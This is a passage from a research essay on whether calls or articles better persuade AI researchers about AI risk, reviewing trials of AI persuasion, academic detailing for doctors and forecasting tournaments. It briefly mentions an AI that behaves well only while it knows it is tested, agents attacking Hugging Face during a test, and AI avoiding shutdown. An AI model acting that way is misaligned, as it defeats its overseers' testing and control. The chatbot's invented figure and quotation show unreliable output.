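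The other two trials don't settle whether information is the explanation. Alavi and colleagues came closest to holding it equal by giving both groups the same five facts, and the chatbot still did better on perceived importance. This is some evidence that information isn't the whole explanation, although the sample was tiny and people could spend much longer with the chatbot than with the essay. Havin and Kleinman equalized neither time nor content. Their live chats had no time limit and still showed no clear advantage. However, the human partners weren't told to persuade anyone, and extra time may not help much if nobody uses it to make a better case.

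None of these trials held both time and information equal while measuring beliefs before and after. They support a narrower claim than premise 3. Conversation with an AI can persuade people more than a short message at first, but its advantage over a longer text is unproven. In the one trial that checked, its advantage over the short message had almost disappeared after a month. The two trials with live human partners found no clear advantage over text, but those partners were ordinary participants, and a specialist such as Gates might have done better.

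An advocate who has only sent short messages could therefore try a fuller article before organizing calls. But information alone may not change what researchers do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations that people said taught them more also changed their attitudes more (a correlation of 0.85 across the conditions of the second study), but there was no such link with their behavior. Giving people information about an issue was one of the best strategies for changing their attitudes but the worst for changing their behavior.

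## Whether answering a person's own objections does the work

According to Premise 4, conversation has an advantage because a caller can tailor the argument to the objections a researcher raises. None of the studies of AI researchers described so far varied whether anyone answered the researchers' objections. Trials with the public have tested tailoring, but the term covers several different things, and many of the trials tested a kind that matters little here.

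### Three meanings of tailoring

A persuader can tailor a message to who the listener is, using facts such as age, political party or job. An advocate who knows only that a researcher works on robotics might pick an example about robots. A persuader can also tailor a message to the reasons a listener gives, but must hear them first. If the roboticist says that people can always unplug a misbehaving robot, the advocate explains why that might fail. Finally, a persuader can tailor a message to what the listener already knows, by skipping familiar material and explaining unfamiliar terms.

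One can do any of these without the others. Two roboticists of the same age may dismiss AI risk for opposite reasons. One may think general AI will never arrive, and the other that it will arrive slowly enough for engineers to fix its faults. Either of them might know the literature on instrumental convergence well or not at all.

The claim about researchers depends on tailoring arguments to the listener's reasons. An advocate can sort a mailing list by field or seniority without talking to anyone, and an article can define its terms for newcomers and let specialists skip ahead. But an ordinary article can't address an objection that its writer didn't foresee.

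### Dialogues about conspiracy theories

The strongest evidence that answering people's own reasons can change their minds comes from experiments on belief in conspiracy theories. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and explain why it convinced them. An AI then argued against those reasons in a live chat. In the original experiments, published in 2024, belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was about as large two months later. The effects were *d* = 0.79 and 1.15, compared with 0.16 in the Miami canvassing trial.

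In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested which parts of the dialogue matter by changing one feature at a time in two experiments with 2,193 American adults. The standard version had three rounds of chat, and participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after.

| Experiment | Version | Change from the standard dialogue | People | Average fall in belief (points) |
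|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard dialogue | None | 333 | 10.9 |
| 1 | Just the Facts | The AI aimed to inform people instead of persuading them | 127 | 11.6 |
| 1 | No Facts | The AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |
| 1 | Concise | The AI kept its replies as short as it could | 137 | 13.8 |
| 1 | Overt | People knew the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
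| 1 | Adversarial | The instructions called the chat a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| 1 | Abstracted Summary | The statement that people rated left out their evidence | 164 | 13.3 |
| 1 | Belief First | People rated their belief before going into their evidence | 137 | 10.3 |
| 2 | Standard dialogue | None, but with a newer AI model | 336 | 14.6 |
| 2 | Single Message | The AI wrote one message and the exchange ended | 364 | 11.8 |
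| 2 | Control | The chat was about pets, firefighters or medical care | 203 | 1.4 |

Only the No Facts version was clearly weaker than the standard dialogue, reducing belief by about a third as much. Its instructions barred the AI from using counterevidence, alternative explanations or any appeal to reason, though it still had to make clear that the theory was false. The AI relied on analogies, stories and appeals to emotion instead, for instance asking people who believed a 9/11 conspiracy theory to think of the victims and first responders.

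The other versions suggest that the AI could persuade people without seeming neutral or being especially friendly. But the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect, so it would probably have missed a change that reduced the effect by a third.

In the second experiment, a single written reply to a person's own reasons had most of the dialogue's effect, at least in the first few minutes. After subtracting the control group's change, its effect was about 79% as large, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. Eighteen of the 354 people in the dialogue group quit, compared with three of the 367 who got the single reply. Assuming everyone who quit kept their original belief reduces the dialogue's lead from 2.8 points to 2.2. Costello and colleagues report no later measurement from these two experiments, so the two-month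 result applies only to the original dialogues.

The standard dialogue beat the control group by 13.1 points, or *d* = 0.88. That *d* is somewhat inflated because the experiment kept only people who rated their theory at 50 or above, so their starting answers had a standard deviation of only 15 points. In the first experiment, ratings after the standard dialogue had a standard deviation of 24.6. Dividing the 13.1 points by 24.6 gives a *d* of about 0.5, which is still several times larger than any of the canvassing effects.

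### The missing condition

To test premise 4, an experiment has to remove the tailoring and keep the facts. None of the versions in *Just the Facts* did this. The AI received the participant's explanation as its opening input in every version except the control chats. In the Just the Facts version, its instructions were to address the participant's claims in detail. In the Abstracted Summary version, Costello and colleagues removed the participant's evidence only from the statement that participants rated, so the AI still saw the evidence and could answer it.

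The No Facts version doesn't help us tell whether answering a person's own objections matters, because an AI that may not use evidence or reasoning can neither present good facts nor answer an objection. We would expect belief to fall less in this version whether people are persuaded by any solid facts about the theory or only by replies to their own reasons.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by showing each believer a message the AI wrote for someone else who believed the same theory. It would contain just as many facts but answer another person's reasons. Costello and colleagues leave experiments that vary the personalization to future work.

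Some of their results hint that tailoring helps. When people whose belief had fallen explained why, most credited facts and logic that dealt with their own claims. That is weak evidence, since people often don't know what persuaded them. The concise dialogues are more informative. They contained 17.7 factual claims on average, compared with 26.2 in the standard version. In the political trial by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, each additional claim went with another 0.30 points of persuasion. At that rate, the concise dialogues should have lost

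(26.2 − 17.7) × 0.30 ≈ 2.6 points.

Instead, belief fell about 2.7 points further than in the standard version, with a plausible range from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more, which excludes the predicted loss. This is only a rough check because the two teams counted claims differently, but it suggests that choosing the right facts matters more than adding extra ones. The right facts might be those that answer the person's reasons, or just the strongest facts about the theory, which are the same for everyone.

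Arguments can reduce belief in conspiracy theories without being tailored to each person. Orosz, Krekó and colleagues (2016), in *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing*, tested three ways of countering well-known conspiracy theories on 813 Hungarians. Rational counterarguments reduced belief, and so did ridiculing the believers, but empathizing with the people the theories accuse had no effect. Tailoring may make arguments more persuasive, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

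### Trials that varied personalization

The trials that varied personalization found small effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, some of the AIs had personal information about the participant. One method gave the AI the participant's initial rating and written reasons before the conversation. Two others also used nine facts about demographics and politics, either to train the AI or to select its replies. The conversations moved opinions by roughly 8 to 11 points. Personalization added 0.43 points on average across the methods (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point.

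All of these methods used people's own reasons, but the AIs without this information were also holding live conversations, so they could answer objections as soon as participants typed them. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore measured only the value of knowing someone's reasons in advance, which was small. This is weaker evidence against premise 4 than it seems, but it suggests that a program of calls probably wouldn't gain much by having researchers fill in a questionnaire about their objections beforehand.

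Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, studied tailoring arguments to people's personal characteristics. They ran 600 ten-minute debates with 900 participants on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

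When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than in debates between two people without them. When GPT-4 didn't have them, the odds were 22% higher, which could easily be chance. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts isolates the effect of personalization. The article originally reported that this difference was significant (*p* = 0.04), but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a calculation error. The corrected estimate is 49% higher odds with personal information, with a confidence interval from 3% lower to 128% higher (*p* = 0.07). Human debaters showed no benefit from the same facts.

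Two other teams found no clear benefit from personalizing messages. In Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, messages that GPT-4 tailored to people's data were not significantly more persuasive than untargeted ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, got a similar result on controversial issues in the United States. This doesn't prove that personalization can't work, as Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) stress in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that people found messages matching their political ideology more persuasive and were willing to donate slightly more to politicians who used them. The difference in donations was about $2 out of $100 for each standard deviation in how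 liberal a person was.

So tailoring an argument to someone's personal characteristics seems to add little. This doesn't count against premise 4, since a caller can know a researcher's age and employer without knowing what she objects to.

### Why facts worked here and not on the doorstep

In the canvassing trial about immigrants, arguments without stories had no detectable effect. In the conspiracy dialogues, evidence and reasoning seem to account for most of the effect. When Costello and colleagues compared individual conversations, shifts were larger in those with more factual rebuttal and more cited sources, but not in those with more storytelling or rapport.

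The subject explains part of the difference. Whether astronauts landed on the moon is a question of fact, and someone who doubts it because the flag seemed to wave can learn that the flag had a rod along its top edge. Attitudes toward immigrants depend much more on sympathy. The conspiracy dialogues were also denser with facts. Except in the No Facts version, each dialogue in the first experiment contained about 13 specific empirical claims, chosen by an AI that could draw on information about nearly every conspiracy theory. The canvassers had only about five minutes.

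Threats to self-image should matter too, but the conspiracy dialogues provide only weak evidence of this. In the second experiment, people who called their theory very or extremely important to their worldview moved 9.8 points relative to the control group, compared with 14.7 for everyone else, but the difference was not significant. Backing down may also be less embarrassing in front of a machine, but *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found comparable effects when participants believed they were talking to a human expert. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concludes that chatbots persuade people despite being perceived as AI. The results may well apply, then, to human callers who have equally good evidence.

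Survey timing also made the conspiracy effects look larger by comparison. Costello and colleagues asked people to re-rate the same statement right after the chat, whereas the canvassed voters answered disguised surveys days to months later.

Deep canvassing may also depend on a person telling the story. When Hackenburg and colleagues instructed an AI to use deep canvassing, it was less persuasive than when they told it only to be as persuasive as possible.

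A technical skeptic resembles the conspiracy believer more than the voter, but only in how she could be persuaded. Her view is about how machines work and what engineers will do, and she can give reasons for it. If one of those reasons is wrong, her conclusion has less support.

But the person trying to persuade her has fewer facts to use. Someone debunking a moon-landing theory can cite settled facts that the believer hasn't heard. Nobody can check what a future AI system will do, and the researcher may know more than the caller about current ones. Gates's "CEO AI" thought experiment contained reasoning, which the No Facts version did not allow, but few facts that an interviewee could verify.

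Researchers who already know the arguments may also be harder to persuade. Conspiracy believers who had heard many counterarguments changed their minds about as much as other believers did, but the effect was about 3.5 points smaller for each standard deviation weaker that people rated the counterarguments they had heard. A researcher who has read the case for AI risk and found it poor is in much the same position, so answering her objections will probably change her view by less than the 13 points seen with conspiracy theories. It should work best where an experiment or a real incident bears on the objection.

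### One objection, three replies

Some of Gates's interviewees objected that companies will test AI systems before they release them. An advocate could respond to a researcher who raises this objection by sending a general essay, sending a paragraph written to answer it, or replying in person.

A general essay presents both arguments for AI risk. A researcher who has never thought about the subject gets the whole case from it, which she would not get from a reply about testing. But she can accept every step of the essay and still expect tests to catch the problem.

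A paragraph about testing would start from her own reason. It could grant that tests prevent many harms, as METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) does, and then explain that some dangers arise before release. For example, a thief could steal the model, or the company could misuse it internally. It could also mention that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. It could end with a deeper problem from *A Closer Look at Before and After* on If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to the book that Soares co-wrote. Engineers have to make a system safe before it is powerful enough to kill them, so they can never fully test their methods in the conditions that matter. If she wants more, Cold Takes' *AI safety seems hard to measure* gives four reasons why apparent success in AI safety can be misleading.

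The advocate can send the same written answer to every researcher who raises the same objection, and each of them can check the sources. But the advocate has to guess what each researcher means by the objection. One may think that tests will reveal any dangerous behavior, while another may think that a company could simply withdraw a product if the tests missed something. An answer that only addresses whether tests are reliable won't satisfy the second researcher.

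A caller can ask which she means. If she says that engineers could run the system for months on computers with no outside connection, the caller could ask whether a system that recognized the test might behave well only until it was over. She might answer that engineers could look inside the system for signs of this. They would then be discussing a technical question that she may understand better than the caller, and an honest caller may have to concede part of it. The written paragraph would have stopped at least one step earlier. But the caller has to answer from memory, and even Gates had only a weak reply to the common objection about normal engineering progress.

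If the result on conspiracy theories also held for AI risk, a single written reply would have about four-fifths of the effect of the whole exchange. A prewritten paragraph would probably have less effect than that, because each message in that experiment answered a detailed explanation from its reader.

### Written replies to common objections

Gates's interviewees raised the same few objections repeatedly, so a text with a reply to each could answer many of them. Altay, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot*, tested this approach on attitudes toward genetically modified organisms. Telling people that scientists agree these organisms are safe improved attitudes compared with a control message. Rebutting the most common arguments against the organisms made attitudes much more positive, whether people saw all the rebuttals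 at once or chose the most relevant ones in a chatbot. People who started with the most negative attitudes changed the most.

This is encouraging for people who want to write a list of replies instead of calling people one by one. But the rebuttals contained more information than the statement about scientific consensus, so they may have worked better for that reason alone.

The AI Risk Discussions website has a text of this kind for researchers. Lukas Trötzmüller wrote it with Gates's guidance, drawing mostly on the 97 interviews but also on his own with 22 effective altruists who were skeptical about AI risk or safety work. In most chapters, readers first see an argument and say whether they agree. Those who disagree can choose an objection, read a reply and say whether it seems plausible. One page covers testing before deployment.

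One reader found the walkthrough more engaging than other presentations because it was interactive and compared different views. Its makers were unsure whether it was the best way to reach people. Readers get only a few options, then a lot of text arguing against the one they chose, and the makers worried that this could make some readers more resistant and do more harm than good. Trötzmüller also thought that some of the arguments needed more rigor.

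A chatbot released in 2025 lets visitors type their own reasons for doubting that AI will kill everyone. It also asks for their age and profession, and its creator wanted it to give each person the information they were missing, so it attempts all three kinds of tailoring. The creator considered about a third of its replies basically perfect. Visitors can rate how much it changed their minds, but some who gave it zero were already convinced. The creator also worried that people who leave a rating may not be typical.

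Several people who tried the chatbot complained about its manner. One asked a single question and got answers to three. Another already thought humanity was playing Russian roulette with five of the six chambers loaded, and the chatbot kept arguing that all six were. A third felt on guard because the site was so clearly meant to convince visitors, and suggested that the chatbot first ask them about their beliefs. The creator replied that acting interested in visitors' opinions would be misleading.

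Neither project compared its users' beliefs with those of a control group, so this feedback is more useful for improving such tools than for judging whether they persuade. The most serious complaint was about accuracy. The chatbot gave one user several dead links, along with a 69% figure and a quotation that weren't in the paper it cited. The creator answered that the site warns about invented links and that most conversations don't involve survey figures. But researchers are likely to ask for sources and check them. A prewritten list covers fewer objections, but its authors can check every reply before anyone reads it.

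## When the listener is an expert: evidence from doctors and forecasters

The trials of dialogue and tailoring used the general public, but machine-learning researchers know much more about the subject and have careers in it. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares found no significant difference in how much views changed at a Harvard event between the 25 people who studied or worked at a university and the 64 who didn't. People who already knew the debate changed their estimates less than newcomers did, although both groups started from about the same estimates. Familiarity with the arguments may therefore affect persuasion more than academic training does, but one evening without a control group can't establish this.

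Better evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have long tested personal visits to doctors in randomized trials, and from two projects in which specialists and forecasters argued about AI risk itself.

### Visits to doctors

In an educational outreach visit, also known as academic detailing, a trained visitor goes to a doctor's workplace to discuss how the doctor treats patients, most often which drugs to prescribe. The researchers Soumerai and Avorn developed the method in the early 1980s. *Professional medical education approaches* lists the usual steps: the visitor finds out what the doctor needs, gives a few key messages, handles objections and sums up. If a doctor prescribes antibiotics for colds, for example, the visitor might learn that patients expect a prescription, and suggest what to tell them instead of prescribing one. Academic detailing resembles Gates's interviews more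 than deep canvassing does, because the visitor brings evidence and responds to the doctor's reasons.

*Educational outreach visits to change health care professional care for patients* (O'Brien, Rogers and colleagues, 2007), a review of medical evidence published by Cochrane, covers 69 randomized trials with more than 15,000 health professionals. It included only trials that objectively measured practice or patients' health, so doctors could not inflate the results by politely claiming to have changed their minds. Compared with no visit, the visits increased adherence to the recommended practice by a median of 5.6 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ran from 3 to 9 points.

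For prescribing alone, the results were fairly consistent, with a median of 4.8 points. That means about one more patient in 21 gets the recommended treatment. This gain is worthwhile because each doctor treats hundreds of patients, whereas persuading a researcher about AI risk changes only one person's mind. For other kinds of practice, such as screening, the median was 6.0 points, but the middle half of the results ranged from 3.6 to 16. O'Brien and colleagues tested eight possible explanations for the variation in results, and none was convincing.

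A newer review, *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing* (Rome, Dancel and colleagues, 2025), gives a similar figure. It covered 118 studies, not all of them randomized. In the 36 with the lowest risk of bias, the share of patients using the targeted drugs changed by a median of 4.0 percentage points in the intended direction. Of these 36, 25 showed a significant improvement in at least one prescribing behavior, which is a generous test because a study that measures several behaviors has several chances to pass.

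The trials provide little evidence on whether the effects last. According to SUPPORT Summaries (2016), a service that condenses medical reviews, most of the prescribing trials in the Cochrane review had short follow-ups. Twelve of the studies also measured patients' health, but the results were largely inconclusive, probably because the studies were too small.

The trials also don't show which part of a visit makes it effective. Luetsch, Wong and Rowett (2023), in *A realist synthesis of educational outreach visiting and integrated academic detailing*, used 43 documents to develop a theory of why visits succeed. They emphasize trust, a continuing relationship and advice tailored to the doctor's own practice. They also think visitors gain credibility by admitting where the evidence is uncertain and by having no hidden agenda. Their advice is sensible for anyone calling a researcher, but the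 synthesis doesn't test premise 4. Prescribing changed as intended in 27 of the 32 studies behind the theory, so there were only five failures to compare with the successes.

### Printed materials for doctors

Print seems to have less effect. In *Printed educational materials*, a 2020 Cochrane review, Giguère, Zomahoun and colleagues conclude that printed materials may slightly improve practice compared with nothing. In the 2012 edition, the median gain across seven randomized trials was 2 percentage points, with results from 0 to 11. But Grudniewicz, Kealy and colleagues (2015), in *What is the effectiveness of printed educational materials*, concluded that print did not improve primary care physicians' knowledge or behavior, or their patients' health.

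The medians for visits (5.6 points) and print (2 points) come from different trials, with different doctors and different habits to change, so the visitor may not account for all of the 3.6-point difference. If researchers tended to send visitors where practice was poor and leaflets where it was already good, visits would look better even if leaflets would have worked just as well in the same places. Many programs also combined visits with other measures, which may account for some of the 5.6 points. The best result for print, 11 points, was better than what most visits achieved.

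A fair comparison of visits and print would randomly assign doctors to receive the same advice in person or on paper. Of the 45 studies in the 2012 edition of Giguère and colleagues' review, 44 compared print with nothing, and the other compared a paper document with the same document on CD-ROM. O'Brien and colleagues found eight trials that compared visits with another method, usually audit and feedback, which means giving doctors a report on their own recent practice. Visits seemed slightly better. In 2020, Giguère and colleagues were still uncertain how effective print was compared with other methods.

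Some evidence on nurses suggests that text may be better at informing people than at changing what they do. *'It depends'*, an overview of 86 reviews, describes one that found that training with face-to-face contact improved emergency nurses' knowledge, skills and behavior, and benefited patients. Written materials for self-study also improved the nurses' knowledge of evidence-based practice. But most of the studies were small, and many relied on the nurses' own assessments.

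### Why a visit to a doctor is an easier case

People who visit doctors to advise them usually give advice that the medical profession largely agrees on. If a doctor doubts that a cheaper drug works as well as a more expensive one, the visitor can point to trials that compared the two. Someone trying to persuade an AI researcher that a future AI system will resist being shut down has no such trials to point to.

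Another difference is that the outcome measured in doctors is what they prescribe. Prescriptions leave records, which makes them a better measure than anything in Gates's interviews, but a doctor can change a prescription without changing her mind. She may have agreed for years that the cheaper drug is just as good and kept prescribing the familiar one out of habit. If visits work mainly by getting doctors like her to act, they are more like Arkose's calls to people who were already interested than like an attempt to persuade a skeptic. The results are still encouraging for getting people to act on what they already believe, since Hobbhahn found that academics who accept the case for AI risk rarely change what they do.

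### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people made forecasts in four stages. About half were superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting short-range questions, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. FRI rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

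The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group changed the other's forecasts much in four months of discussion.

Several people thought the tournament wasn't a fair test of persuasion. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed no participants with substantial expertise in machine learning. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never really encountered the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and that a couple of months probably wasn't enough to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. FRI designed its next project partly to test these complaints.

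### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

That project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together, try to state each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the collaboration, which brought together 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk in April and May 2023. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

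The skeptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, along with other material on AI risk. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists, including one from DeepMind. Both groups argued on a forum, and every two weeks each participant had a one-on-one video call with someone from the other side. FRI moderated about 35 of these calls, each an hour long. The median concerned participant spent 31 hours on the project. The median skeptic spent 80 hours, around a hundred times the length of one of Gates's interviews.

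Participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, which FRI defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| 11 concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

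The gap between the medians shrank by about five points, but the skeptics' median rose by only 0.02 points, and their mean fell. Five skeptics raised their estimates because they had changed their minds, a sixth did so only to correct a typing error, and four lowered theirs.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and these participants now thought regulation or a slowdown more likely. Only one cited a better understanding of how often other species had gone extinct after humans arose, which sounds like an argument from the debate. Without these explanations, readers could easily have attributed the whole five-point shift to the discussions.

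### Why the two sides stayed apart

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the groups understood each other. In a final survey, each group summarized the other's best arguments much as the other had put them. The concerned participants knew, for instance, that the skeptics distrusted long chains of theory and thought killing everyone would be very hard. But some participants still felt misunderstood, and Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach.

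Disagreement about the next few years didn't explain much either. The participants and organizers suggested about 250 events that might change people's minds by 2030, and FRI turned 33 of them into short forecasting questions. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by 1.2 points.

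Part of the reason is arithmetic. A consistent forecaster's present estimate equals the average of the estimates she expects to hold later. A skeptic at 0.1% therefore cannot expect more than a 10% chance of moving to 1% or above, because that chance alone already contributes

10% × 1% = 0.1%.

Any consistent skeptic with an estimate this low will predict that she probably won't change it much. That shouldn't discourage an advocate who has evidence she doesn't expect.

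Some of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (a median of 90% among skeptics and 88% among the concerned). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The groups' estimates were much closer for the chance of a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, at 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned.

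The two groups also had different assumptions about how the world works. The skeptics assumed that it usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, but they would update on real demonstrations of dangerous behavior. Both groups would also find it highly informative if their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people would take such a change as a sign of new evidence. If so, persuading one respected researcher could also persuade others who never have a one-on-one conversation about AI risk.

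The project is weaker evidence against conversation than it first appears. FRI chose skeptics who were still unconvinced after four months of argument in the tournament, and asked them to look for the sources of disagreement, not to reach agreement. The project had no control group, and because the skeptics had both calls and reading, we can't tell from the result which was more persuasive.

Experts who work with their opponents sometimes report changing their minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), about 34% of scholars who had taken part in these collaborations reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. The scholars rarely gave up their original theory. These are self-reports, so they are easier to compare with the answers Gates collected than with FRI's probabilities.

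A later FRI report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, scored the 2022 forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, so their records give neither group much reason to defer to the other. On one AI question, superforecasters had expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Math Olympiad in 2035, and experts in 2030. Kestin and Soares report that AI systems were already good enough to do this by March 2026. The FRI report did not ask participants for new estimates of AI risk, so it doesn't show whether such surprises have changed the skeptics' minds.

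### Are skeptical researchers more like the doctors or the forecasters?

Personal visits changed doctors' practice modestly, while weeks of argument hardly changed forecasters' probabilities. The sizes of these effects are hard to compare because a shift of five percentage points, which is typical for doctors, would have multiplied the median skeptic's estimate by about 50.

Like the doctors, many researchers are busy specialists. Gates and Field found that many know little about this question, so a visitor can tell them something new, as visitors do with doctors. The skeptics in FRI's project, by contrast, had spent months on the question and were far more skeptical than most researchers. The median skeptic gave a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe, while the median researcher in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment.

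AI researchers may resemble the forecasters more than the doctors, since a caller has no accepted guideline on AI risk to pass on and informed people dispute the main claims. The researchers who rated introductory texts for Gates and Burns disliked speculation and asked for empirical evidence, much as FRI's skeptics did. A machine-learning researcher may be even harder to persuade than a superforecaster, because a researcher can dispute a caller's technical claims from experience. One skeptic in FRI's project admitted that a question about computing costs was completely outside their expertise.

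The forecasters are a better guide than the doctors to whether persuasion will change the beliefs of researchers who have studied the case for AI risk and rejected it. If 80 hours of reading, calls and expert sessions barely changed the forecasters' minds, one more hour of the same arguments probably won't change these researchers' minds. New evidence is more likely to persuade them, and an advocate can send it in writing. Neither the doctors nor the forecasters closely resemble researchers who have never considered the question, because the doctors heard settled advice and the forecasters already knew the debate.

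The medical trials are more useful when an advocate wants a researcher to do something specific, such as test a model for a known kind of deception. A researcher can agree that the test is worth running while still thinking extinction is very unlikely. One of FRI's skeptics wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

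## Other explanations and the trial that would separate them

A call could persuade a researcher better than an article even if the caller never answered an objection. The researcher may pay more attention to a call, or may trust a friendly colleague more than an author they don't know. These would be real advantages, though an advocate might be able to get them with less effort. But calls may only appear more persuasive, either because researchers tell interviewers what they hope to hear or because the news changes researchers' minds and the interviews are wrongly credited.

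### Attention

A call usually gets more of a researcher's attention than an article does, but most researchers never take the call. Arkose's emails had a 2.3% response rate. If 1,000 researchers were invited to a call and accepted at that rate, 23 would have a conversation. If reading an article carefully changes a person's beliefs half as much as a call does, 46 careful readers among the same 1,000 people would match the total effect of the calls.

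Keeping people in a conversation isn't enough to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports experiments in which AIs and people tried to change British participants' opinions on policy in text conversations. In one version, the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a champion debater, with roughly 55 words per message instead of almost 300 and a wait of about a minute and a half. The slowed AI kept people talking for about as many turns (6.4 against 6.5), but it moved their opinions 4.2 points less on a 0–100 scale. This may be because it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

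This doesn't rule out attention as an explanation. People may look at something else while they wait for a reply, and the number of turns doesn't measure how closely they read.

### The messenger

Gates's interviewees talked to a pleasant Stanford researcher who knew the subject. To measure the messenger's effect, an experiment has to keep the words the same and change who people think they come from. Two experiments on false beliefs did this with an AI.

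Boissin and colleagues had an AI argue against a belief that each of 955 participants had described. They told some participants that they were chatting with an AI and others that they were chatting with an expert. Confidence in the beliefs fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other poorly supported claims, and the label made no significant difference. But the word "expert" only implied a human. In their final comments, 45% of the expert group clearly described their partner as human, while 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

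Ballot and colleagues got a different result in August 2026 with 554 people who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. Confidence fell by 7 points when they introduced the AI as an AI. It fell by 13 points when they introduced it as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. But they excluded 87 people from the human-label group for doubting that their partner was human, and excluded nobody from the AI-label group for a similar reason. Doubters may be harder to persuade in general. About 180 people remained in the human-label group, so if none of the 87 had changed their minds, the average fall would have been

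13 × 180 ÷ 267 ≈ 9 points.

Most of the gap could therefore come from the exclusions. Ballot and colleagues acknowledge that they may have kept the most gullible people. They also suggest that people care more about who they are talking to when the subject is their health.

Their participants saw the supposed humans as more neutral than the AI, which statistically explained much of the difference. That is a problem for a caller who openly represents a cause. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. Warning people beforehand that ChatGPT was biased against their political party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. Those who got the strongest warning wrote and argued more. Researchers who take the caller for a campaigner may react the same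 way, but they may also distrust a campaigner's essay, so this isn't necessarily a reason to prefer either format.

The experiments with expert persuaders tested a different part of the messenger's influence. Participants didn't know whether they were typing to a person or an AI, so nobody could benefit from a reputation. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the average shifts were:

| Persuader | Preparation or experience | Shift in opinion (points) |
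|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 |
| The best online workers | Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | At least the semifinals of a major competition | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Practice against the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |

The AI did better than all of them, beating the debaters by 4.6 points before they were coached. It tied with the coached debaters when it had to write at their speed and length. Human persuaders who said they relied more on stories, shared values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

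So skill makes some difference, but in typed conversations with strangers, being human gave no visible advantage. This evidence doesn't cover contact from someone the researcher already respects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that messages from friends and doctors can be unusually effective with people who know them. A call from a former supervisor might be much more persuasive than one from an equally skilled stranger.

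### Courtesy

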